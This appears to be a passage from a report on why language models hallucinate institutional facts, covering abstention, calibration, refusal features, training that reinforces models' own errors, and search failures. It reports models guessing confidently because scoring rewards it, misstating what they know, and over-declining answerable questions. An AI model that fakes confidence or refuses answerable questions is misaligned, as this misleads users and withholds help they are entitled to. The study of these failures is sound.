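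The answer key also has weaknesses. A language model wrote it, and three people checked only a sample of 100 pairs, though they checked it twice. Researchers also need to keep updating the key as government rules change. If a benefit threshold rises in April, a model that gives the new figure will contradict a reference answer written in March.

### Whether different models make the same errors

People sometimes check one model's answer by asking another. This works best if the two models make mistakes on different questions. Alansari and Luqman measured how far this is true by comparing the sets of questions, $A$ and $B$, on which two models hallucinated:

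$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models, 66.8% for two versions of Grok 4, 65.8% for two DeepSeek models and 61.6% for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance explains only part of this, although models with high error rates will share many errors by chance. The two Claude models hallucinated on 33% and 36% of questions. If their errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 21%, a third of the 61.6% that Alansari and Luqman found.

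GPT-5's errors overlapped by less than 35% with those of most other models, and the researchers conclude that its errors are more distinct. They may be, but the low overlap is weak evidence for this because GPT-5 made far fewer errors than most of the others. For example, Noon, an Arabic model, hallucinated on 85% of questions, so even if it had failed on every question that GPT-5 got wrong, their overlap would have been only about 30%.

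The choice of questions probably also raised the overlaps, since 327 questions are in the test only because several of these models had failed on them. The measure also doesn't show whether two models gave the same wrong answer. In the court study, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 favoured different justices, so they could both be wrong about a case and still disagree. Disagreement between two models is therefore a useful warning that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, particularly if the same developer made them.

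### Prominence, age, precision and language

The most consistent finding is that models are more accurate about prominent subjects. Dahl and colleagues measured this effect among Supreme Court cases, and in the WikiProfile tests models recalled facts from popular Wikipedia pages more reliably. The usual explanation is that prominent facts appear more often in the training data. But citations and page views measure that frequency only indirectly, and the poor results for the appeals court in Washington show that a court's reputation can be a poor predictor of accuracy. Applying the pattern to a parish council or a small learned society is an inference, though a reasonable one.

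Age affects error rates less directly. Old economic figures and the oldest Supreme Court cases had high error rates, but so did the most recent ones, and in the Seshat test models did better on earlier periods. A plausible explanation is that error rates depend on how much people have written about a period, which tends to be little for the distant past and the last few months. If so, models may make fewer errors about a famous medieval university than about a government agency that opened last year. None of these results separates the effect of age from that of the amount of text about a period, and volatility further complicates the results for economic figures.

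In the TDBench questions about current facts, models often gave the right answer with the wrong start date, which shows directly that the more precise requirement is harder to meet. Error rates were also low for places and high for naming a district court. This fits the idea that errors increase with the number of plausible answers, but places and courts differ in other ways too. A cleaner test would be to ask models for the same founding date to the century, the year and the day, and compare the error rates.

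Models usually do worst in languages with little online text, but training a model for a language does not guarantee good results. The four Arabic-focused models in Alansari and Luqman's test hallucinated on 69–85% of questions, far more than GPT-5 or the Claude models. They were also much smaller than most of the other models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of Arabic training itself. Chinese models generally did well on the questions about China's examinations, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the large amount of Chinese text in their training data. But Gemini 3 Pro, which was not developed in China, scored almost as high as the best of them.

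## Why models answer when they should say they do not know

A model's error rate depends on how often it abstains as well as on what it learned in training. If its training data contains nothing about a society's treasurer, it can still avoid giving a false name by declining to give one. This is clearest when the requested record does not exist, because no guess could be correct.

### Requests for records that do not exist

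In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs some of the world's most used research archives, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that have never existed. *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano's article for Scientific American, gives the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository as examples.

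Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT writes an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of those questions cite made-up sources, so the figure isn't a hallucination rate. Falls added that proving a unique record doesn't exist is much harder. A librarian can check a journal title against catalogues, but the only copy of a letter may be in an uncatalogued box or at another institution. The ICRC has even had to explain that it isn't withholding information when it can't find a reference. Invented records can therefore waste an archive's time and make people trust it less.

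McQuirter (2026), in *AI for Archival Research?*, describes the same problem at the Hagley Museum and Library, but also notes that chatbots help the library by bringing in researchers who might not otherwise have noticed its collections.

Invented sources have also reached the scholarly literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. These citations disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent.

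Language models can abstain from answering, though they do it unreliably. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, so the ICRC goes too far when it claims that chatbots always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists.

In 2025, Bang and colleagues measured this by asking 13 models, mostly from 2024, about things that don't exist. The test used 8,000 recombined names of species and medicines, and 1,950 names that language models made up for businesses, events and products. Models often recognised their own inventions, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers then searched the web to check that nothing by those names existed.

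They asked each model to describe these things, and another model judged whether the reply treated them as real. The table shows how often six of the models treated them as real, averaged over the two sets of names, and how often the same models declined to answer questions whose answers are on Wikipedia.

| Model | Treated a made-up thing as real | Declined a question Wikipedia answers |
|---|---|---|
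| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% |

Models that declined to answer more of the real questions tended to accept fewer made-up things, so a low acceptance rate may only mean that a model declines often. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception. It declined most of the real questions but still accepted 40% of the made-up things.

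Declining a question that Wikipedia answers isn't always a mistake, since the model may not be able to recall the answer. Qwen2.5 14B declined far fewer of these questions than Claude 3 Haiku, but 78% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 51% of Claude's. Developers have since replaced these models.

### Three kinds of confidence

People may call an answer confident because its tone is firm, because the model gave it a high probability, or because the output includes a claim to know the answer. A confident answer may have only some of these features.

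Suppose one model gives 1911 a 15% probability of being the Larkhill Society's founding year and spreads the rest over dozens of other years, while another model gives 1911 a probability of 99%. If the software picks 1911 in both cases, both models may write "The Larkhill Society began in 1911", and readers can't tell from the sentence how probable each model rated that year. Something similar probably happened when a chatbot gave OpenAI three different titles for one dissertation. It sounded confident each time, but it probably didn't give any of the titles a probability near 100%.

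If a user asks a model whether it knows the answer, the model generates that reply as text too, with probabilities separate from those of the answer. Training can make a model's claims about what it knows match its accuracy, but doesn't guarantee it.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models claim to know with how accurate they are. Analysts often test a forecasting model on past events, which is a fair test only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes. Some check this by asking the model what it knows. To test whether this works, the researchers built FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 share prices and 333 interest-rate outcomes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

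In one question, models had to choose the inflation rate for June 2023 from 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess by someone who doesn't know. Each choice therefore showed both which rate the model picked and whether it claimed to know it.

Models can often answer such questions correctly without knowing the fact. Repeating the previous month's figure would give the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, and the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months. The researchers therefore excluded those numerical facts from the accuracy score and gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

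| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know less than it did, which is the opposite of hallucination. It knew 76% of the controlled facts and claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The paper's more detailed figures imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, which makes the gap on the same facts about 31 percentage points instead of 38.

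Some of its correct answers were also presumably lucky. If GPT-5 knew a share $k$ of the facts it disclaimed and guessed at random on the rest, then

$$0.61 = k + 0.27(1-k), \quad\text{so}\quad k \approx 0.47$$

The model would then have known nearly half the facts it said it didn't know. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but chose the right one, $55.51.

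Part of the gap may come from the multiple-choice format, which tests recognition. A model may recognise $55.51 in a list but be unable to recall it, in which case "I do not know" would be a reasonable description of its recall. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices, which fits this explanation. The gap was much smaller for the Federal Reserve's decisions, which are probably easier to recall.

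GPT-5's claims were still informative. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know, and it disclaimed knowledge of nearly all the controlled facts from after its September 2024 knowledge cutoff. The two Qwen models claimed knowledge of about 70% of the facts, but those claims barely predicted whether their answers were right.

A model can also keep claiming to know things after its knowledge runs out. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it still often claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, seven quarters later. If it behaves similarly with officeholders, its claims would be most misleading about people who took office between those dates. The lag was one quarter for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, though GPT-4o's rose to six with a different threshold.

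An instruction can change how often a model claims to know an answer, with little effect on its accuracy. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each outcome, the share of outcomes it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The same instruction raised DeepSeek-V3.2's share from 37% to 46%, also with little change in accuracy. The study covers only US financial facts, so these gaps may differ in size for institutional histories.

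### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Researchers at Anthropic also looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier model, to see what makes it decline to answer (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). They broke its activations down into features, which are components that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a particular person or a type of request.

Some of these features lead the model to reply that it can't answer, and they appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It didn't recognise the name, the "can't answer" features stayed active, and it replied that it had no definitive record of such a sports figure.

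When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for familiar names and known answers had activated and suppressed the "can't answer" features. The researchers then artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model said he plays chess.

This mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The model apparently recognised his name but couldn't recall a paper, and then produced a plausible title. The features for known names and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson,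 a less well-known researcher.

The evidence comes from only a few short prompts and one model. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get clear effects. Activating the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

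Earlier work on other models supports the general idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features inside the models responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones. One of the latter responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

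Strengthening this feature made the smallest Gemma 2 chat model decline nearly every question about unknown things, and removing the feature's direction from the weights made it decline far fewer than usual. The effects were weaker in the two larger models the researchers tested.

These features were found using the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to declining. This would explain why models with similar knowledge can decline at very different rates.

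More recent work shows that a model can have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar without using it to decline questions. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 chat models on 1,440 Polish names and some fabricated ones. In every model family, a simple classifier could tell the real names from the fabricated ones using the model's activations. But only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer without intervention. Changing the strength of a single familiarity direction in that model could raise its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero.

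The forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* similarly reports that activations in Llama 3.1 8B indicated whether a question had an answer, but that this signal was distinct from the model's tendency to abstain.

A model can also be familiar with a name without knowing much about what it refers to. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that familiarity and factual knowledge are separable in Bielik, a Polish family of models, and in two Gemma-4 models. The behavioural part of the study covered only athletes, however, so its relevance to institutions is indirect.

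### When the institution is familiar but its history is not

A user might ask for the catalogue number of a report that an ICRC delegate wrote in 1917. Any large model will recognise the ICRC's name, but it is unlikely to have learned the number. If the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku also applies to institutions, the familiar name could switch off the default refusal, and the model could then write a plausible number. The same request about the Larkhill Society should be less likely to produce a made-up number, because an unfamiliar name would leave the refusal on.

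This extrapolates from questions about athletes and researchers, but OpenAI makes a related point about partial knowledge. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in the language, but a model that knows some Māori has to work out whether it knows enough, which is harder. Likewise, a model that knows a lot about the ICRC has to distinguish what it knows about the organisation from what it knows about one document.

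*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes models' wrong answers to questions about scientists to learned associations between people and particular institutions, awards, roles or fields. These associations can override a decisive detail in the question. Fame alone doesn't explain which false answer a model gives, because the models hallucinated less often when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. For one configuration of a GPT model, the hallucination rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others.

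These associations may explain why invented records look right. A model that links the ICRC with delegates, prisoners of war and Geneva can combine these into a convincing description of a report that nobody wrote. Karpathy's supposed paper fits the same pattern, since both he and the paper are associated with deep learning.

Models usually still make fewer errors about famous institutions overall, because they know more of the answers. The prediction is that, among questions a model can't answer, it will abstain less often when it recognises the institution. Researchers could test this by asking who was treasurer of various famous and obscure societies in 1931, keeping only the questions the model never answers correctly in many attempts, and comparing how often it abstains for each group.

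### Why guessing pays

The familiar-name mechanism doesn't explain why training leaves models so ready to guess. OpenAI blames the way developers score them. Most tests report only accuracy, so a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If a guess has probability $q$ of being right, the expected scores are

$$\text{guess: } q \qquad\qquad \text{abstain: } 0$$

Since $q$ can't be negative, guessing never lowers the expected score. Even a blind guess at a birthday is occasionally right, so a model that guesses scores higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know. Guessing can lower the expected score if wrong answers lose points, but OpenAI argues that accuracy-only tests still dominate the rankings that developers try to climb.

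OpenAI compared two models on SimpleQA. For every 100 questions, the older o4-mini gave 51 more answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 2 more right and 49 more wrong. This scoring would still put o4-mini first because it ranks models by accuracy.

Testing a model doesn't change its weights, but developers can use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and they can use the same kind of scoring as a reward during training. In both cases, they favour guessing, whether or not they intend to.

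However, developers can resist the general pressure that the incentive argument describes. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions even though this did not improve its accuracy. In Bang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the Wikipedia questions and GPT-4o only 4%, although their developers presumably faced similar rankings. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the documentation for Gemma 2 reports that adding examples of refusals to its training improved factual accuracy.

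Accuracy scoring doesn't fully explain the confident tone either. If the right year is 1911, "Possibly 1911, but I'm not sure" will normally earn the same point as "1911", so a model could express doubt about its guess without lowering its score. The tone might instead come from training on people's judgements, if people prefer replies that sound sure. The SimpleQA results don't show whether it does.

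A model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds correct answers, so expressing doubt instead could matter a great deal. The ICML 2026 position paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* proposes, as its title suggests, metacognition, here meaning a model's ability to assess its own knowledge. When a user asks for a treasurer's name, a tentative answer could be more useful than a confident one or a refusal, provided that the doubt reflects how likely the name is to be wrong.

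The FinDendro results suggest that this is difficult even for capable models. GPT-5 could have given many of its answers with more confidence, while the Qwen models did little better than chance on facts they claimed to know. Rewarding models more for abstaining would probably reduce the Qwen models' false claims, but it could also make GPT-5 withhold more of what it knows.

### How training can reinforce a model's own errors

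Training can also teach a model false statements that were not in the original documents. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning on factual questions. In the usual method, a model writes several attempts at each question, including its thinking, and software scores only the final answers. Training then makes the whole text of a successful attempt more likely, including any false statements in the thinking.

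In one example, the correct answer is Mount Everest. The model places the mountain in Arizona while thinking and later retracts this, but the attempt still earns a full reward. Trying out a wrong idea and then rejecting it can be a useful habit in mathematics, but on a factual question it may give the model practice at stating something false.

The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families, the largest with 30 billion weights. They used questions about a collection of stories and articles and, separately, general trivia. Another language model picked out false statements from successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. For a false statement $h$, they calculated a memorisation score:

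$$m(h) = \text{average recall after training on } h \;-\; \text{recall just before}$$

Recall, which here means how often the model chose the false statement, rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for statements from rewarded attempts. It rose by 0.17 points for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set, so it's unlikely that the models had simply become more confident in general. The models also became much more likely to generate the rewarded statements, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format.

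Retracting a false statement gave almost no protection. On the trivia questions, scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect tended to be stronger for harder questions. The training method compares attempts at the same question, so when only one or two succeed, it reinforces them more strongly, along with any errors they contain.

After training on the false statements, the models also rejected them less often. When "None of the above" was the correct option, the share of cases in which a model chose it fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points. For the largest Qwen model on the story questions, it fell from 41.6% to 24.0%. The share did not fall consistently on questions outside the training set.

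Atmakuru and Goyal caution that these figures don't measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. A model may choose a false statement from a list that it would never write unprompted. The average rise of about 5 points is also modest, and the models are much smaller than the leading assistants. But false statements appeared in 27–55% of the sentences in the models' thinking, so even a small effect on each could add up.

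Suppose a model in training has to name a society's founder. It lists three presidents, two of them invented, before giving the right founder. The reward would reinforce the invented names along with the correct answer. A user who later asked about the presidents might get a false name that the model had learned from its own output. This error differs from those in the singleton theorem, which arise because a fact is missing from the training data.

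Other kinds of further training can have a similar effect. Atmakuru and Goyal cite earlier studies in which training a model on examples containing unfamiliar facts increased hallucination, possibly because the examples teach it to state things it has no stored basis for. If so, training a model on the correct names of a few obscure treasurers could make it more likely to invent the names of others.

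The memorised errors persisted through a second round of training. A common technique that keeps a model close to its starting point lowered the memorisation score on the story questions by only about half a point. Developers could instead check each statement in a model's thinking and penalise false ones, but this takes a lot of work when the model writes thousands of words. It might also discourage models from trying out and rejecting ideas, a habit that helps them with mathematics and programming.

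## What looking up the record fixes and what it leaves

A model that can look up a society's treasurer doesn't need to have memorised the name. But retrieval takes several steps, and each can fail. The model has to decide to search, find the right page, open it, rely on it even when it differs from the model's memory, and cite it as the source. If no page contains the answer, the model has to decline to answer.

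### One question through the chain

Suppose a user asks, "Who was director of the Larkhill Society in 1996?" The answer is Peter Lunn, who held the post from 1992 to 1999. Jane Orr joined the society in 1994 as its librarian, succeeded Lunn and is still director.

| Step | How it can fail | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to search | The model answers from memory, where Orr's name is the most common | "Jane Orr" |
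| Find the right page | The search returns a history of the Larkhill Trust, a different body | The name of the Trust's director |
| Open the page | The model reads only a snippet: "Jane Orr, director, joined in 1994" | "Jane Orr" |
| Use the page | The page names Lunn, but the model still gives the name from memory | "Jane Orr" |
| Cite the page | The model links to the current staff list | "Peter Lunn", with a link that doesn't mention him |
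| Abstain | No page covers 1996, but the model answers anyway | An invented name |

Three of these failures produce the same wrong name, so a tester needs a log of the model's searches to tell them apart.

For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three versions of an OpenAI model, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It said he was and cited PayPal's own website, where an old article still described Chriss as chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

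### The gain on the same questions

Walters and colleagues measured what search adds by asking models the same questions with and without it. The questions covered 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers reported. The facts included athletes' clubs, companies' revenue and senior officers, deaths, and warnings on medicine labels. The researchers tested Luna and six configurations of downloadable models. With search, every model received the same ten results for each fact and could open the pages.

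In one task, the models judged whether a statement was accurate. Half the statements gave the current value and half gave the outdated one. Accuracy was 46–58% from memory, about the same as guessing, and 77–94% with search. Search improved each model's accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points.

These percentages leave out abstentions, so they understate the benefit of search. From memory, GLM-5.3-Flash gave 104 right verdicts and 90 wrong ones, and it abstained on most of the rest. With search, it gave 361 right and 24 wrong, answering about twice as many questions with about a quarter as many errors. On open questions, where a model can't just guess between two verdicts, Luna's accuracy rose from 23% to 92%.

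The test favoured search in some ways. All the facts had changed since training, so the models' memories were of little use. For 62 of the 223 facts in this part of the study, the page the researchers had taken the answer from wasn't in the search engine's top ten results, so they added it. A real search would have missed that page, though another result might have contained the same fact. But Luna did even better with OpenAI's own search tool, which had no added pages, judging 97.5% of the statements correctly.

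Search helps less when questions require more than reading a value off a page. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, collected 144 difficult questions about fast-changing facts from three existing tests. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of them correctly from memory and 70.1% with OpenAI's search. Search improved the scores of all 13 models in the main comparison by 2 to 31 points.

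On Google's FACTS benchmarks in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search. The two tests use different questions, so the 7.4-point difference doesn't measure how much search helped. Search added about 44 points if the model could have answered 40% of the search questions from memory, but only about 4 if it could have answered 80%. Measuring the gain would require running the search questions with search switched off.

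### How search can lower accuracy

Hu and colleagues also tested two of the models with other search services. The table shows the percentage of the 144 questions that each model answered correctly.

| Search service | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Anthropic's | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's | 70.1 | 42.4 |

Every service helped Qwen, a smaller downloadable model, but three of the four made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was from memory. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $m$ be a model's accuracy from memory and $r$ the share of questions on which search leads it to the right answer. On the remaining questions, the model reads unhelpful pages and is right with probability $w$. Then

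$$\text{accuracy with search} = r + (1-r)\,w$$

If the model ignored unhelpful pages and used its memory instead, search could never lower its accuracy. But unhelpful pages can displace a correct memory, which makes $w$ smaller. Search then does harm whenever

$$r < \frac{m-w}{1-w}$$

A model that knows more needs a better search service to benefit from searching. GPT-5.4's $m$ is 0.486, so if $w$ were 0.20, search would have to lead to the right answer on at least 36% of questions to break even. Qwen's $m$ is 0.167, so if its $w$ were 0.10, about 7% would be enough.

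The quality of the results doesn't fully explain the differences, because Qwen did only slightly better with OpenAI's service than with Tavily. GPT-5.4 may be better at using its developer's own tool. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4 lost 11 correct answers overall with Tavily, and a single group of 31 questions accounts for the whole loss.

Hu and colleagues tested which pages mislead models by giving GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents instead of a search tool. It answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it received only the right documents. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%, and a mix of outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question reduced it to 55.6%. For example, a question might ask for a worldwide record when a newer page gives the record for the United States. A model that always trusts the newest page would also be wrong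 about who directs a national society if a page about the director of its Scottish branch were more recent than the correct page about the national body.

The researchers then added false pages, some of which were old claims with a new date. Accuracy fell to 43.1%, and to 34.0% when they also hid the web addresses. Models seem to rely heavily on these addresses. When the researchers swapped the addresses of true and false pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points.

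Search can also make a model more likely to confirm outdated claims. Walters and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B outdated claims about 50 athletes' clubs. It confirmed only one without any evidence, but 16 of 49 with search results. It probably hadn't learned the new clubs, since its accuracy from memory across all the facts was only 58%, but it tended not to confirm claims it couldn't check. Pages that listed the old club weakened that tendency.

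### Where the chain breaks

Models differ greatly in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Developers' instructions about when to search explain only part of such differences. When GPT-5.3 was given the instructions written for o4-mini, which searched on 634 of the prompts, it still searched on only 169.

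The researchers also collected 690,754 exchanges donated by 310 ChatGPT users. About 6% involved a web search, although the share has been rising. Many of the others needed no search, but someone who assumes that ChatGPT has looked up a society's director may be reading an answer it gave from memory.

On prompts where GPT-5.3 chose to search, it scored 3.50 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 2.81 when the researchers switched search off. Claude's score fell slightly with search, from 3.41 to 3.29. A language model assigned these scores. In checks of such scores, it came within one point of human graders only 67–77% of the time, so Claude's small drop may mean little.

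All four models scored higher on the prompts they answered without searching. Amani and colleagues infer that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. This is plausible, but those prompts may have been easier. Forcing the models to search on them would have shown whether searching improved the answers.

A model that searches may still not read the pages it finds. In Walters and colleagues' tests with fixed search results, the models answered without opening a page in between 3% and 76% of cases. Luna did so in 10% of cases with the researchers' tool but in 54% with OpenAI's, so the rate depends on the tool as well as the model.

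Answers that relied on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The gap was much wider for the downloadable models' answers about athletes' clubs, at 20.2% and 2.1%, though the 2.1% is a single error in 48 answers. Some of the gap may reflect differences between models, because Qwen3-8B, one of the weakest, opened the fewest pages.

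A more direct test used the outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When Gemma-4-31B had to search, it confirmed 14 of 50, all without opening a page. With the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt, the model confirmed none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Giving a model the page also removes the competing results, so reading may not account for the whole improvement.

Snippets are especially risky when an old and a new answer can both be found. For the athletes, 72% of the result lists showed the current club in a snippet and 70% showed the old one. The figures were similar for facts about companies' senior officers, which are most like the question about Lunn and Orr, but the study included only 13 of those facts.

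A model can give the old answer even with the right page in its prompt. Qwen3-8B still confirmed 8 of 49 outdated claims about clubs. To see why, the researchers examined the model's layers while it read a list of facts that named the old club and a page that named the new one. In the failed cases, the new club at first ranked above the old one in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had affected the computation, but not enough to change the answer. The old club was also in the prompt, so this wasn't purely a conflict between the page and the model's memory. The researchers observed the layers without intervening in them, so they can't say what caused the reversal.

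In another task, the models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. When the researchers repeated the user's request after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 failures.

On Hu and colleagues' harder questions, GPT-5.4 had more trouble using the evidence than finding it. In their review of its failures, the search results lacked the necessary information in only 27.8% of cases. In the rest, the model had retrieved what it needed and still answered wrongly. When they supplied any missing documents, the model still could not answer correctly from the full set in 88.9% of the cases.

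Citations offer some protection, but only to users who open them. Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer. Between 1% and 9% of the models' answers had such a citation. When the researchers asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A user who opened the link would usually have discovered the error. Opening the link would not have exposed the error in the PayPal answer, because the cited page was also out of date.

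A reply based on a search can also contain claims from memory. Amani and colleagues split replies into separate claims and found that at least 15–20% had no support in any page the search returned. In ChatGPT's replies, the unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A reply might take Lunn's name from a page and the dates of his term from memory, with one link that appears to cover both.

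### Assistants tied to one institution's documents

An institution can avoid some of these problems by restricting an assistant to its own documents. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, runs on Anthropic's Claude models and draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two pilots. The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026.

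Assessors call a GOV.UK Chat answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question, so the 10% inaccuracy rate is not a hallucination rate. The assistant used retrieval throughout, so the rise in accuracy from 76% to 90% doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval. The Government Digital Service attributes the rise to its data scientists' work and to better models. It also reports that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures for those assistants. The CitizenQuery benchmark can't supply comparable figures because it scores replies claim by claim.

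GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none. The service has reduced the number of unanswered questions by asking users to clarify ambiguous ones instead of guessing or declining to answer.

Historical archives have gaps that current guidance doesn't. The European Parliament's archive offers an assistant called Archibot, also based on Claude. It answers questions from digitised documents and lists its sources. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, by Finn and Khosrowi, a historian and a philosopher, examines how archives present such tools. Archibot's instructions asked users to keep to the years 1952 to 1994 and to debates from 1999 to 2004. If a user asks about an official who served only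 in 1996, the assistant should say that its collection doesn't cover that year. If it said that no such official existed, it would be mistaking a gap in the collection for a fact about the Parliament.

Finn and Khosrowi worry that users will overlook such gaps. Archivists choose what to digitise, which can make groups already neglected in the archive even less visible. Scanning can lose evidence such as a change of ink or handwriting, and software that converts scans into text introduces errors. Even dry administrative papers reflect what an institution wanted to preserve. Yet the Parliament's website invited people to chat directly with the documents, as if nobody had selected or interpreted them.

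They accept that these assistants can be very useful for finding documents that share a theme but no keywords, and that the answers sometimes warn of bias in the sources. They don't measure how often the assistants are wrong. They also accept that dates and lists of attendees are more reliable than other information in the sources. So if someone asks who was director in 1996, the main danger is that a document is missing. If someone asks why the director resigned, the minutes may be available but give only the board's side.

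### Audits of assistants that can search

Audits of public assistants test the whole chain at once, but they count very different things as errors. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

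The EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This figure covers accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, so a correct answer with a misleading attribution could count. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented and outdated details, appeared in 20%. The 20% figure is the closest of these to a factual error rate. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

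In one of the accuracy errors, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope several months after his death, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. However, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in the later study, according to ASIS International. Developers have released several generations of models since then.

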